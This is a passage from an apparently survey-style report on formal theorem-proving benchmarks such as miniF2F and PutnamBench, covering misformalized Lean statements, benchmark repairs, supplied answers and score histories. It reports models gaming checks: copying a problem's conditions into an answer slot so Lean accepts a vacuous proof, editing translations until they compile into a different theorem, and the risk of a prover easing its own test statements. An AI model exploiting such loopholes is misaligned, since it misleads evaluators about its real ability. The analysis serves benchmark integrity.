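Here q is the estimated chance that the next attempt succeeds, c is the number of tokens it is expected to use, and λ sets how much weight the user gives to token use. The estimate of q depends on the number of failures so far, how similar the failed proofs are, and how varied Lean's error messages are. If the value drops to zero or below, the system abandons its current set of lemmas and starts a new one. On a set of 85 PutnamBench problems, this method used 28.2% fewer tokens on average than a fixed number of attempts, while solving about the same share of problems. The team simulated the decisions on stored proof attempts, and a larger Goedel model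 had already solved all 85 problems, so the savings on a full benchmark could be quite different.

Sawin's objection that two provers need the same budget for a fair comparison still applies. To address this, Rute proposed publishing the whole curve of score against compute, which he noted requires no new experiments.

The cost of a given score has fallen steeply. In March 2025, Tsoukalas paid about $20 to run o3-mini once on all 657 problems, or 3 cents each, and it solved none. Aleph's first run, in November 2025, solved 76% of the benchmark for roughly $42 per problem attempted, assuming each unsolved problem used its full $100. In October 2026, h1 with DeepSeek V4 Flash solved 89% for $1.08 per problem, about a fortieth of Aleph's cost. Higher spending therefore can't explain h1's better score, though Moalla and colleagues can't measure how much the newer models gained from seeing Putnam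 material in training.

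## Errors in the formal statements

Both benchmarks contained some statements that were false as written, and no amount of compute can produce a valid proof of a false statement. It is harder to notice when a statement is weaker than the exam problem, because a prover can then earn full credit for easier work with a correct proof that the kernel accepts. Researchers call any formal statement that doesn't match the meaning of the original problem a misformalization. A stricter checker can reject faulty proofs, such as those of DeepSeek-Prover-V2 that passed because of a Lean bug, but it can't detect a misformalization.

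### How a statement goes wrong

Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh (2025), in *miniF2F-Lean Revisited*, checked all 488 miniF2F problems by hand. One of the unprovable statements they found, slightly shortened, is:

```
theorem algebra_5778 (r : ℝ)
    (h₀ : r ^ (1/3 : ℝ) + 1 / r ^ (1/3 : ℝ) = 3) :
    r ^ 3 + 1 / r ^ 3 = 5778
```

One problem assumes that the cube root of r and its reciprocal add up to 3, and the goal is to prove that r³ + 1/r³ = 5778. This is routine on paper, since cubing the assumption gives r + 1/r = 18 and cubing again gives the result. But Mathlib defines powers of negative numbers through the complex numbers, so when r is negative it returns half the cube root of |r|. For example, its cube root of −8 is 1 instead of −2. The number r = −(3 + √5)³, about −143.6, therefore satisfies the assumption, because Mathlib's cube root of it is (3 + √5)/2, which adds up to 3 with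 its reciprocal. Yet r³ + 1/r³ is about −3 million for this r. Ospanov and his co-authors proved in Lean that a counterexample exists. The shortest repair is to add the assumption `0 ≤ r`.

Missing brackets can have the same effect. In another miniF2F statement, the product of the factors 1 + 1/2ᵏ was written as `∏ k in Finset.Icc 1 n, 1 + (1 : ℝ) / 2 ^ k`. Lean parses only the first 1 as the factor and leaves the fraction outside the product.

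Other statements are true but ask for too little. Problem 12 of the 2000 AMC 12 asks for the maximum of an expression in three non-negative integers whose sum is 12:

```
theorem amc12_2000_p12 (a m c : ℕ) (h₀ : a + m + c = 12) :
    a * m * c + a * m + m * c + a * c ≤ 112
```

This goal only requires proving that the value never exceeds 112. A full solution also has to show that the value can equal 112, as it does when a = m = c = 4. Similarly, the statement for problem 6 of the 1983 IMO included the inequality but left out the second half of the problem, which is to determine when equality holds.

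Added assumptions make a problem easier from the other side. Problem 4 of the 1990 AIME is an equation with three fractions, and miniF2F assumed that none of the denominators is zero:

```
    (h₁ : x ^ 2 - 10 * x - 29 ≠ 0)
    (h₂ : x ^ 2 - 10 * x - 45 ≠ 0)
    (h₃ : x ^ 2 - 10 * x - 69 ≠ 0)
```

The exam gave no such hints, and the theorem is true without them. Because Lean defines 1/0 as 0, a prover without the hints has to rule out each zero denominator by calculation. For example, if x² − 10x is 29, the left-hand side of the equation is −1/80 instead of 0.

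An extra assumption does no harm if the proof never uses it. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), which describes Google DeepMind's collection of research-level problems in Lean, mentions that Boris Alexeev used Aristotle to prove a Paul Erdős problem whose formal statement had an unintended hypothesis. The proof did not use that hypothesis.

The type of a number matters too. Both of these lines are correct Lean:

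```
example : (1 : ℕ) / 2 * 2 = 0 := by norm_num   -- natural numbers
example : (1 : ℚ) / 2 * 2 = 1 := by norm_num   -- fractions
```

In Lean, division of natural numbers rounds down, so 1/2 is 0. If a statement doesn't specify the number type, Lean infers it from both sides of the equation, so 1/2 can mean either 0 or one half. Some miniF2F statements covered only non-negative real numbers, although the original problems covered all real numbers.

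The remaining errors come from features of Lean that surprise people who know the mathematics. The fragments in this table are simplified examples, not benchmark problems.

| Feature | Lean code | Likely intention | Meaning in Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtraction of natural numbers | `(n : ℕ) : n - 1 + 1 = n` | True for every n | False for n = 0, because 0 − 1 is 0 |
| Automatically inserted variables | `(n : ℕ) (h : 5 < N) : 3 < n` | `N` is a typing error for `n` | `N` is a new variable, so nothing is known about `n` |
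| Default parameters | `(n : ℕ := 5) : 0 < n` | n is 5 | n is any natural number, and 5 is only a suggested value |
| Distance on `Fin 3 → ℝ` | `dist (0 : Fin 3 → ℝ) 1` | Distance from (0, 0, 0) to (1, 1, 1), which is √3 | Largest difference in any coordinate, which is 1 |

Lean accepts all four without an error message.

### miniF2F before and after correction

Researchers knew early on that miniF2F had errors. In 2022, Jiang and colleagues published their English solutions in a copy of the benchmark that already contained many corrections, but they ran their experiments on the original statements so that their scores could be compared with earlier ones.

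Ospanov's team, from Huawei and the Chinese University of Hong Kong, corrected more than 300 of the Lean statements. They found 16 that were unprovable, 13 in the test half and 3 in the validation half. In the test half, they also listed 40 problems as simplified and another 45 as excessively simplified, meaning the goal had changed significantly. If these groups don't overlap, 98 of the 244 test problems had one of the three faults. The corrected benchmark, miniF2F-v2, includes a Lean proof of every statement, so all of them are provable.

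One of the two corrected versions still includes the answer in the statement, and the other withholds it, as the competitions do. The scores below are for the version that includes the answer, and each prover had 32 attempts per problem.

| Prover | Test, original | Test, corrected | Excessively simplified problems, original | The same 45, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 | 50.0% | 41.0% | 46.7% | 22.2% |
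| Goedel-Prover-SFT | 58.2% | 48.4% | 73.3% | 28.9% |
| Kimina-Prover, distilled 7B | 65.2% | 59.0% | 73.3% | 53.3% |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2, 7B | 73.4% | 68.1% | 82.2% | 60.0% |
| Goedel-Prover-V2, smaller model | 82.0% | 74.2% | 93.3% | 80.0% |

Every prover scored 5 to 10 points lower on the corrected test set, even though the corrections made 13 more problems solvable. Goedel-Prover-V2 solved eight of those 13, and the other provers solved four or five each. The stronger models lost less on the problems whose original statements had been excessively simplified. Goedel-Prover-SFT's score on these problems fell by 44 points, while that of its successor, Goedel-Prover-V2, fell by 13.

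Goedel-Prover-V2 fell from 200 solved problems to 181, but the three groups account for a net loss of only two. It solved six fewer of the excessively simplified problems, four fewer of the simplified ones, and eight more of the repaired ones. The remaining net loss of 17 must come from the other 146 problems. Some of those statements also changed, and results from 32 attempts can vary by chance, so the fall from 82.0% to 74.2% does not cleanly measure how much the simplifications had helped.

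Some corrections also may not have restored the exam's difficulty. One school problem asks for the distance between the two points where the curve y = x² meets the line x + y = 1. The original statement represented the coordinates as four real numbers and gave the equations they satisfy. Ospanov and colleagues class this as excessive simplification, and their version defines the curve and the line as sets of points in Mathlib's Euclidean plane. Their version is closer to the English, but a student would write down the coordinates at once, so it mostly adds work with Mathlib's definitions.

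A problem from the 2021 AMC 12B is another example. The original statement used a quotient for each logarithm, such as `Real.log 80 / Real.log 2`. The corrected one uses Mathlib's logarithm to a given base, `Real.logb 2 80`, which is defined as that quotient. Three of the five provers in the table failed on the new wording, more because of the unfamiliar notation than the mathematics.

Corrections can also introduce errors. In the version that withholds answers, the same AMC problem has the options 2, 4, 6, 30 and 32, but the exam's options included 0, 1 and log₂ 5. The right answer, 2, is on both lists, so the theorem is still provable.

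On the validation half, the excessively simplified problems lowered Goedel-Prover-V2's score much further, from 86.1% to 52.8%. Several developers trained models on the validation statements, and Goedel-Prover-V2 was trained on proofs from one of those models. Exposure to the original wording may explain part of the difference between the halves, although they also contain different problems.

### How scores passed the ceiling

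Thirteen statements in the original test set are unprovable, so the highest possible score is 231 of 244, or 94.7%. Several published scores are higher. Each of these implies that at least a certain number of the statements were repaired, because a false statement has no valid proof. Delta Prover in the table is a proprietary system from the comparison by Varambally and colleagues.

| System | Solved | Fewest of the 13 statements that someone had repaired |
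|---|---|---|
| BFS-Prover-V2 | 232 (95.1%) | 1 |
| Delta Prover | 234 (95.9%) | 3 |
| Hilbert | 242 (99.2%) | 11 |
| Seed-Prover | 243 (99.6%) | 12 |
| Leanstral 1.5 | 244 (100%) | 13 |

The best-known repaired copy in mid-2025 came from the Kimina-Prover team. Ospanov and colleagues credit that team with fixing five unprovable theorems, while the copy used for Goedel-Prover-V2's published scores had eight repairs. Even if all eight were among the 13, five faulty statements would remain and the highest possible score would be 98.0%. Hilbert and Seed-Prover both scored above that, so either they used a more thoroughly repaired copy or some of the 13 faults were never in the copy they started from. Cleaner copies, such as Harmonic's, existed.

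Seed-Prover's file probably had no unprovable statements left, because Goedel-Architect later proved the only problem Seed-Prover failed to solve, which came from the 2007 IMO shortlist. It is unclear from the scores whose repairs the ByteDance team used.

The inference is stronger for Leanstral 1.5. Mistral AI did not say which copy of miniF2F it used, but it reported 100% on both halves, which is possible only if all 16 faulty statements had been repaired or replaced.

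The change of file also makes the last stretch of progress look steeper. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI provers, dates the largest Kimina-Prover's score of 92.2% to 10 July 2025 and Seed-Prover's 99.6% to 31 July. Seed-Prover was a much stronger system, but no prover could have made that jump on the original file.

A score near 100% also does not show whether the benchmark still contains simplified statements. Developers usually notice the unprovable statements, because those problems stay unsolved, and removing them raises the highest possible score. Removing the simplifications makes the test harder, so a developer who removes only the unprovable statements gets the easiest version of miniF2F.

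### Repairs to PutnamBench

A second person read every statement in PutnamBench, but forum members still found errors on the day of its release. In UT Austin's announcement thread, David Renshaw pointed out a problem with Putnam 2008 B5, which the benchmark's paper prints as an example, 23 minutes after the first post. The formal statement used default parameters for two conditions that should have been fixed definitions. Ten minutes later, Adam Topaz found the same mistake in 1988 A2.

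Eric Wieser found the next group of errors in August 2024. Lean's automatic insertion of variables was still on in the files, and it had added variables that made no sense to a handful of statements. He drafted a correction.

Putnam 2013 A5 took much longer. The task is to prove that if an inequality between the areas of triangles holds for all points in the plane, it also holds for all points in space. The first version defined the area of a triangle as the volume of the region it encloses. In the plane, this volume is the ordinary area, but a flat triangle in space has no volume, so every area in the conclusion was zero and the inequality became 0 ≥ 0.

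By March 2025 the statement correctly used a two-dimensional measure, but on `Fin 3 → ℝ`, with its unusual distance. Joseph Myers, another forum member, thought this would probably give the area of the largest of the triangle's three shadows on the coordinate planes. For the triangle with corners (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), each shadow has area 0.5, while the true area is about 0.87. Using `EuclideanSpace ℝ (Fin 3)` would give the right area up to a constant factor, which does not affect this inequality.

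Myers concluded that formal statements are hard to trust until someone has proved them. This is a difficulty for PutnamBench, which publishes no proofs so that models can't learn them. miniF2F-v2 publishes proofs, which show that each problem is solvable, but future models can train on them.

That same month George Tsoukalas thanked eight people for corrections and new problems. Five of them co-authored the AlphaProof paper, so developers of provers were repairing the benchmark well before Aleph did. Tsoukalas wanted to use a language model to check the whole benchmark for errors, but had not found the time.

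Aleph did much of this correction work as a by-product. It had both the Lean statement and the English problem, and when the two didn't match, it proposed a correction. Logical Intelligence checked all 28 corrections (about 4% of the benchmark) by hand, and the PutnamBench maintainers accepted them.

These repairs apply to the Lean version. The Isabelle version still had at least one faulty statement, for Putnam 2023 B6, in late 2026.

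### A prover that corrects its own test

Letting Logical Intelligence correct the problems it was tested on was risky. The company had a commercial interest in a high score, and a correction that made a problem slightly too easy would have helped it. Neither Lean nor Comparator can detect such a correction, because both take the trusted statement as given.

Several facts reduce the concern. In its first run, the company left out every problem whose statement Aleph had changed. It counted such problems in later runs, but only after a manual check. The maintainers, who don't benefit from Aleph's score, made the final decision on each correction. Aleph was 87 problems ahead of the next system on the leaderboard, so the 27 corrections made by January 2026 can't explain its lead. Every later prover is also tested on the corrected wording in the official file, so a correction that made a problem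 too easy would raise the scores of EasyProver and h1 as well as Aleph's.

The maintainers approved all 28 proposals, but they could have done so because the proposals were carefully prepared or because the review was light. A stronger safeguard is that the English problems are public, so anyone can compare them with the Lean statements.

This process probably found more errors that made a problem impossible than errors that made it easier. When a statement is unprovable, the prover's repeated failures prompt someone to check it, but a statement that is too easy is counted as solved, and the error is noticed only if someone scrutinizes the successful proof. Logical Intelligence doesn't say how many of the 28 errors were of each kind.

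*Formal Conjectures* uses provers in the same way, but deliberately. AlphaProof tries to prove and disprove new statements before they enter the collection, and most of the results that people then inspect reveal misformalizations. The collection also contains more than 2,700 easy test statements and supporting facts, which can expose incorrect definitions. One definition, for example, required every coefficient of a polynomial to be odd. In Lean, a polynomial has a coefficient for every power, and those above its degree are 0, which is even, so no polynomial met the definition.

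By late 2026 contributors had fixed 291 misformalizations in this collection of 7,559 statements:

| Origin of the error | Fixed |
|---|---|
| Lean syntax, such as missing brackets | 9 |
| Lean's types and operators | 103 |
| Wrong quantifier or connective, or a missing condition | 140 |
| A convention that the source left unstated | 23 |
| A misquotation in the literature | 15 |
| A mathematical error in the source | 1 |

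Almost nine in ten of the errors arose in the translation into Lean. Unexpected behavior in Lean itself, which dominated the early complaints about PutnamBench, accounts for little more than a third. The largest group is ordinary slips that a careful reader could find without running any code. People make the same slips when translating between human languages. Myers recalled that draft translations of olympiad problems often have "integer" instead of "real" or omit "positive", and that team leaders usually catch this before the exam.

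The number of fixes is a poor guide to the number of errors. The 291 fixes amount to about 4% of the collection, a similar share to Aleph's 28 in PutnamBench. But when the developers audited a frozen sample of 100 statements, they found at least 14 that did not match their sources. Four were unprovable, three were too weak, and seven differed from the original but were at least as hard. The figure of 28 did not come from a comparable audit, so PutnamBench's true error rate may also have been higher.

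### Correcting a benchmark or freezing it

Wieser argued in March 2025 that maintainers should correct an evaluation benchmark whenever they find a mistake. Corrections can invalidate old scores, but so can any update to Lean or Mathlib, because it changes how hard the problems are. He expected that if everyone instead kept using one old version of Lean, the resulting models would do well on the benchmark but be much less useful to people working with current software. Myers added that a newer Mathlib has more definitions, so more problems can be stated cleanly.

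Jiang and colleagues kept statements they knew to be faulty so that results would remain comparable. Correcting a benchmark makes new scores harder to compare with old ones. Aleph's later totals, for example, include problems whose wording changed around the time of Seed-Prover 1.5's result. Rerunning every old system after each correction would be too expensive.

*Formal Conjectures* combines the two. Its main collection changes constantly, but its numbered snapshots are fixed, and corrections go only into the next snapshot. Each score therefore refers to one exact set of statements, but known errors stay in existing snapshots. The audited sample still contains its four unprovable statements, so nobody can score more than 96% on that snapshot.

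For miniF2F and PutnamBench, numbered versions would have prevented more confusion than either policy alone. miniF2F was supposed to have them, but competing copies appeared instead, so readers must infer from the arithmetic which faults a developer had removed. PutnamBench avoided this problem by keeping one official copy. Its scores usually come with the number of problems, so readers can see when problems were added but not when their wording changed.

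### Which way the errors pushed the scores

On miniF2F, the errors mostly raised the provers' scores. The unprovable statements lowered scores by at most 5.3 points, and in practice by less, because the provers of the time could not have solved all 13 problems anyway. The simplified statements raised scores by more than that for every prover Ospanov's team tested. For 2024 and 2025 models, 5 to 10 points is a reasonable estimate of the combined effect, though some of the corrected statements are harder only because of their notation. The effect is probably smaller for the strongest provers, judging by how much less Goedel-Prover-V2 lost on the simplified problems than its predecessor did.

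The evidence for PutnamBench is thinner. If all 28 statements that Aleph corrected had been unprovable, Hilbert's 70.0% would have been about 73% of the provable problems, and the 580 problems that Seed-Prover 1.5 solved would have been about 92% instead of 88%. These adjusted figures are upper limits, and trivial statements like the first version of 2013 A5 inflated scores. Trivial statements could have mattered most at the start, because when the best system had solved eight problems, one accidentally easy statement would have been an eighth of its score. These effects are far too small to explain the rise from 1 solved problem to 672.

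Misformalizations can only bias a perfect score upward, because a valid proof of every statement shows that none of them is unprovable. Each misformalization still in the file either made the perfect score easier to reach or required a proof at least as hard as the one the exam asked for.

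## Supplied answers and the step from English to Lean

Even an error-free formal statement can give a prover more information than a contestant gets. Contestants often have to find an answer before they can prove it, and they have to work out what the English problem statement means. In most benchmark runs, the prover starts with both the answer and a finished Lean translation.

### Answers written into the theorem

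Problem 5 of the 1997 IMO asks for all pairs of positive integers x and y for which x^(y²) = y^x. miniF2F states it like this:

```
theorem imo_1997_p5 (x y : ℕ) (h₀ : 0 < x ∧ 0 < y)
    (h₁ : x ^ y ^ 2 = y ^ x) :
    (x, y) = (1, 1) ∨ (x, y) = (16, 2) ∨ (x, y) = (27, 3)
```

The symbol ∨ means "or", so the theorem lists the whole solution set. From the list, a prover could also guess that x is always a power of y, since 16 = 2⁴ and 27 = 3³. For y above 1, substituting x = y^k turns the equation into k = y^(k−2), which leaves only k = 3 and k = 4. A contestant has to think of this substitution without seeing the pairs.

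The Lean versions of multiple-choice AMC questions likewise keep only the right option. In 2021, Zheng and colleagues acknowledged that proving a supplied answer is "at times, a much easier exercise" than finding it. They expected this to become a problem for fair comparisons with humans, since many IMO problems ask for an answer. For multiple-choice questions, they suggested a fairer test in which provers would try every option and score only for proving the right one.

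That test multiplies the compute required by the number of options. In *Efficient Proof Generation for Lean Statements with Multiple Candidate Answers*, Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained small provers that are given all the candidate answers at once, choose one and prove it. These provers matched the accuracy of trying each answer separately while using about a sixth of the tokens.

Most miniF2F problems come with supplied answers. In *Discover and Prove*, Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026) count 197 among the 244 problems in the test half (194 in one table), which they had Lean experts rewrite without the answers. Many are school exercises in which knowing the answer helps little. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, working in English, found all 197 answers.

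The effect is larger on harder problems. One version of the corrected benchmark, miniF2F-v2, withholds the answers to IMO and AMC questions, which make up 65 of the 244 test problems. The five provers that Ospanov and colleagues tested each solved four to nine fewer problems on this version than on the corrected version with answers, a drop of 1.7 to 3.7 percentage points.

### PutnamBench's two tracks

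PutnamBench keeps the answer separate from the theorem. According to UT Austin's website, roughly 60% of Putnam problems ask for an answer as well as a proof, while Liu and colleagues count 340 of the 660 problems then in the Lean version, or 52%. The files for these problems have two blanks. miniF2F-v2 uses the same layout for the IMO problem above (the comments are new):

```
abbrev imo_1997_p5_solution : Set (ℕ × ℕ) := sorry   -- the answer

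theorem imo_1997_p5 (x y : ℕ) (h₀ : 1 ≤ x ∧ 1 ≤ y) :
    x ^ y ^ 2 = y ^ x ↔ (x, y) ∈ imo_1997_p5_solution := by
  sorry                                               -- the proof
```

The symbol ↔ means "if and only if". The original theorem only required a proof that every solution is on the list. That would be useless if the prover had to fill in the answer, because it could answer "all pairs" and have nothing left to prove.

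On the with-answer track, the prover gets the known answer and writes only the proof, while on the no-answer track it must supply both. When UT Austin released the benchmark in July 2024, the team ran its baselines only with the answers filled in, and George Tsoukalas knew of no system that tried both to find an answer and to prove it.

Liu and colleagues published the first result without supplied answers in April 2026. In their system, gpt-oss-120b solves the problem in English and checks its own work for up to 30 rounds. It then writes its answer into the Lean statement, and Goedel-Prover-V2 gets 32 attempts at the proof. The system solved 36 of the 660 problems, including 19 for which it had to find the answer. Goedel-Prover-V2 had solved 43 with the answers supplied.

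The main difficulty for this pair of models was proving the answers rather than finding them. gpt-oss-120b got 293 of the 340 right (86%), but Goedel-Prover-V2 could prove only 19 of those. Liu's team could not rule out that gpt-oss-120b had seen the answers in training. On miniF2F, the system solved 201 problems, compared with 215 for Goedel-Prover-V2 with supplied answers. All of the system's answers there were right, so the rewritten statements were probably harder to prove.

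Splitting the work in two helped a great deal. The prover solved 57 problems on miniF2F and 23 on PutnamBench when Liu's team gave it each statement with both blanks.

By October 2026, the live PutnamBench leaderboard stood at 100% on both tracks, including the one without supplied answers, according to Ganguly and colleagues' comparison of published results, which does not name the system responsible. Supplied answers therefore no longer explain the top score, provided the leaderboard accepts only real answers.

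### What counts as an answer

Lean can check that an answer is correct, but it can't tell whether the answer is informative. Suppose the problem is to find all real x with x² = 4, an example from Lin and colleagues. The expected answer is the set {−2, 2}, but a prover could write:

```
def solution : Set ℝ := {x | x ^ 2 = 4}
theorem find_all : {x : ℝ | x ^ 2 = 4} = solution := rfl
```

`rfl` proves that two things are equal by definition. Here the answer repeats the question, and Lean accepts it. Liu and colleagues often saw models copy a problem's conditions into the answer when both blanks were visible, and they removed those proofs by hand.

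Yes-or-no questions have the same loophole. Adam Topaz pointed it out in UT Austin's announcement thread within an hour of the first post. His example was the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture related to the prime numbers that was then unproved and carried a million-dollar prize. In simplified form:

```
def solution : Prop := RiemannHypothesis
theorem million_bucks : RiemannHypothesis ↔ solution := Iff.rfl
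```

This proves that the Riemann hypothesis is true if and only if the Riemann hypothesis is true. Topaz first considered requiring a Boolean value, true or false, but realized that Lean can turn any proposition into a Boolean without anyone knowing which value it has.

Mario Carneiro, another forum member, proposed requiring answers in a normal form, meaning a fixed way of writing them. The answer to a yes-or-no question would have to be literally `True` or `False`. An expression provably equivalent to one of them wouldn't be enough, because every proposition is. Under this rule, he noted, a proof of the theorem above really would earn the million dollars. The rule concerns how the answer is written, not what it means, so it can't be part of the theorem, and a separate program has to check the expression.

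A normal form is easy to define for truth values and whole numbers, but Putnam answers can also be sets, functions or formulas. Tsoukalas said it was unclear in general how to distinguish a closed-form answer from a restatement of the problem. Eric Wieser thought a benchmark could reasonably leave out answer-finding.

Lin and colleagues avoid the problem by limiting what their provers can propose. A prover may add an answer only if all the candidates it was given are integers or finite decimals, and the new answer must also be an integer or finite decimal. This blocks restatements without requiring the correct answer, but it excludes many Putnam problems. The alternative is to compare each answer with a reference answer. Either way, a no-answer score depends on a rule outside Lean's kernel. Ganguly and colleagues don't describe the rule behind the 100% in their table.

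### From an English problem to an accepted proof

In 2025, Ospanov and colleagues tested the whole task on miniF2F, starting from the English text. A translation model wrote up to 128 Lean versions of each problem, and a prover then had 32 attempts at one that compiled. Lenient grading counted any completed proof, while strict grading excluded proofs of theorems much simpler than the contest problem.

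The table gives test-set results for the better of their two translators, from the Kimina-Prover team.

| Prover | Original, lenient | Original, strict | Corrected, strict | Corrected with answers withheld, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimina-Prover, distilled 7B | 60.2% | 35.2% | 58.6% | 52.0% |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2, 7B | 69.7% | 40.2% | 60.2% | 52.5% |
| Goedel-Prover-V2, smaller model | 77.5% | 49.2% | 69.7% | 61.5% |

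The best pairing scored 49.2% on the original benchmark under strict grading. The same prover scored 82.0% when it started from miniF2F's own Lean statements, so much of its usual score depended on what those statements supplied.

The paper's abstract gives lower figures for the original benchmark. It reports an improvement from 40% to 70%, but the 40% matches the result for DeepSeek-Prover-V2 and the 70% matches the result for Goedel-Prover-V2. With Goedel-Prover-V2 for both figures, the improvement is 20.5 points instead of 30. The abstract also says that the best such pipeline reaches about 36%, which is close to the result for the Kimina translator with the Kimina prover. Perhaps the team added Goedel-Prover-V2 late and didn't update the abstract.

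Bad translation explains only part of the gap between lenient and strict grading. On the original benchmark, Goedel-Prover-V2 scored 28 points lower under strict grading, although human experts judged 90.6% of the translations to be accurate. Some of miniF2F's English texts had been simplified to match the Lean code. The English version of the 1997 IMO problem, for example, listed the three pairs and asked for a proof. Even a faithful translation of such a text could produce a theorem that was too easy. With corrected English, the gap shrank to 4.5 points.

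The last column is closest to what a contestant faces, but it may still overstate what an unaided system can do. In one place, the paper says that experts picked the first translation that was both valid Lean and faithful, help that an unaided system would not have. But elsewhere it says that they judged only the first translation that compiled.

Translating was also hard to separate from solving. When the English left out the answer to an IMO inequality, OpenAI's o4-mini worked it out and wrote it into the theorem, which made the prover's job easier. Unclear English causes other errors. One problem is to find x when the endless nested root √(x + √(x + …)) equals 9. The translator Herald cut the expression off after four roots, which produced a true theorem but not the one the problem describes.

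### Who grades the translation

Developers usually have language models judge translations, because experts are slow and expensive. Herald's developers had one model translate the Lean back into English and another compare the result with the original. Herald scored about 97% on miniF2F by this method, with 128 attempts. When Ospanov and colleagues had Lean experts check the translations, the figure fell to 66% across the benchmark's two halves.

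The two figures don't measure quite the same thing, because the experts checked only the first translation that compiled. Even so, the automatic judge was unreliable in both directions. With one attempt per problem, it was stricter than the experts, passing 49.6% of Herald's test translations to their 55.3%. With 128 attempts, a judge that makes random mistakes has many chances to accept a bad translation.

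In an earlier test, *FormalAlign* (Lu, Wan and colleagues, 2024) mixed each correct miniF2F statement with 21 altered ones, for example with a changed constant or exponent. On the test half, only 51% of the statements that GPT-4 accepted were correct. This corresponds to accepting about 4% of the altered statements, which would be a respectable error rate if bad translations were rare, but here they far outnumbered the correct ones.

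Translation has improved sharply since then. *Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026) tested translation on 227 statements from university textbooks. A translation passed if it compiled and both GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro rated its faithfulness at least 9 out of 10. Three human reviewers also checked a sample of 59 translations by Harmonic's Aristotle. The reviewers judged 47 of them faithful, and the test agreed with their majority verdict on 54.

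GPT-5.2 with access to Lean and search tools produced valid code for 87.2% of the statements, but only 57.7% passed the faithfulness test. Human reviewers confirmed that most of the rejected translations were wrong. Most of the gain in valid code came from Lean's error messages, but nearly half of that gain failed the faithfulness test. A model that keeps editing a translation until Lean accepts it can end up with a different theorem.

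Without tools, the newest models in the study did far better than GPT-5.2. As the only judge this time, GPT-5.2 accepted 83% of the translations from GPT-6 Astra and 83% of those from Claude Opus 5.5, compared with 21% of its own unaided ones. A closer review of 54 rejected translations from the two newer models found only four real errors. In most of the other cases, the judge was wrong. Language models did this review, and one of them, Claude Opus 5.5, was partly reviewing its own work. Zhang and colleagues had checked the procedure against human labels, and Lean proved that nine pairs of translations with different grades were equivalent.

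Lin and colleagues found a way to catch some translation errors without a judge. If a problem has only one answer and Lean accepts proofs of two different ones, the translation must be wrong. In one of their problems, the task is to find how many children can share 12 candies if each gets 4. One translation required only that the answer divide 12, so both 3 and 6 were provable.

They applied this test to 626 problems from recent AMC and AIME contests and the MATH dataset. It flagged 1.8% of the translations by GPT-5.6 Sol and 6.1% of those by three open translators. These are minimum error rates, because the test misses any wrong translation for which the provers can't prove two answers. In the main experiment with the open translators, the provers found a proof for only 46% of the statements, and nearly 12% of those had two provable answers.

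## Pace compared with models that answer in ordinary language

A model that answers in English can skip the translation into Lean. In 2021 such models were behind formal provers on school problems, but by mid-2025 the best of them solved about four times as many Putnam problems as the best open formal prover. Formal provers exceeded that score within about six months.

### Best scores by date

The first table gives record scores on the 244 problems in miniF2F's test half. The 2025 dates come from *From Solvers to Research*, and the October 2024 score comes from *InternLM2.5-StepProver* (2024), which introduced a step-by-step prover with a critic.

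| Date | Prover | Score | Budget per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2021 | GPT-f | 29.2% | 8 searches |
| February 2022 | Expert iteration (Polu and colleagues) | 36.6% | 64 searches |
| May 2022 | HyperTree Proof Search | 41.0% | 64 searches |
| September 2023 | Lyra (Isabelle) | 51.2% | 200 attempts, with human informal proofs |
| August 2024 | DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 | 63.5% | 204,800 attempts |
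| October 2024 | InternLM2.5-StepProver | 65.9% | 256 searches |
| February 2025 | BFS-Prover | 72.95% | Searches at three settings, pooled |
| April 2025 | DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | 88.9% | 8,192 attempts |
| 10 July 2025 | Kimina-Prover, 72B | 92.2% | Extra training during the test |
| 31 July 2025 | Seed-Prover | 99.6% | Medium setting |
| July 2026 | Leanstral 1.5 | 100% | Not stated |

PutnamBench grew over the same period, so its table lists the number of problems. An H20-day is one day of computing on a single H20 chip.

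| Date | Prover | Solved | Share | Budget per problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | GPT-4o | 1 of 640 | 0.2% | 10 attempts |
| March 2025 | Self-Play Theorem Prover | 8 of 657 | 1.2% | 4,096 attempts |
| April 2025 | DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | 49 of 658 | 7.4% | 1,024 attempts |
| 31 July 2025 | Seed-Prover | 331 of 657 | 50.4% | 18 H20-days |
| September 2025 | Hilbert | 462 of 660 | 70.0% | 1,840 attempts on average |
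| 30 November 2025 | Aleph | 500 of 660 | 75.8% | $100 limit |
| December 2025 | Seed-Prover 1.5 | 580 of 660 | 87.9% | 10 H20-days |
| 22 December 2025 | Aleph | 637 of 672 | 94.8% | $300 limit on unsolved problems |
| 6 January 2026 | Aleph | 668 of 672 | 99.4% | $1,000 limit on unsolved problems |
| 25 August 2026 | Aleph | 672 of 672 | 100% | $500 more on the last few |

Sources disagree on the details of the March 2025 score. UT Austin gives 4,096 attempts and 657 problems, while Varambally and colleagues list 3,200 attempts and 644 problems.

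On miniF2F, the first published score above 30% came in February 2022, and the first above 90% came 41 months later, in July 2025. On PutnamBench, the same rise took less than five months, from 31 July to 22 December 2025.

Both figures are rough because the records come in jumps. PutnamBench has no published record between 7.4% and 50.4%, so an unpublished system may have passed 30% as early as May 2025. Allowing for such gaps, the climb took 38 to 46 months on miniF2F and 4.5 to 8 months on PutnamBench, which makes it roughly five to ten times faster on PutnamBench.

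Scores can also be published long after a system acquired the ability. DeepMind used AlphaProof at the IMO in July 2024 but published its benchmark scores in November 2025. Budgets also changed from one record to the next, and Aleph's jump in December came from a higher limit and more expensive models. Corrected statements matter less here, because Aleph would still have solved 622 of 672 problems (92.6%) in that run without the 15 whose statements it corrected.

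Scores rose faster on PutnamBench partly because provers used methods that researchers had already developed on miniF2F, which came out almost three years earlier. miniF2F's range of difficulty probably contributed too, since it runs from one-step exercises to IMO problems and a steadily improving prover moves through it slowly. The faster rise doesn't mean that Putnam problems were easier for provers, which had spent most of a year below 10% on PutnamBench.

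### School problems in English and in Lean

More than half of miniF2F's problems come from MATH, so in 2021 Zheng and colleagues could compare their provers' results on these problems with the published scores of GPT-3, OpenAI's general-purpose model at the time. The comparison used GPT-3's scores on the same two MATH subjects, algebra and number theory.

| System | Algebra | Number theory |
|---|---|---|
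| GPT-3, in English | 6.0% | 3.9% |
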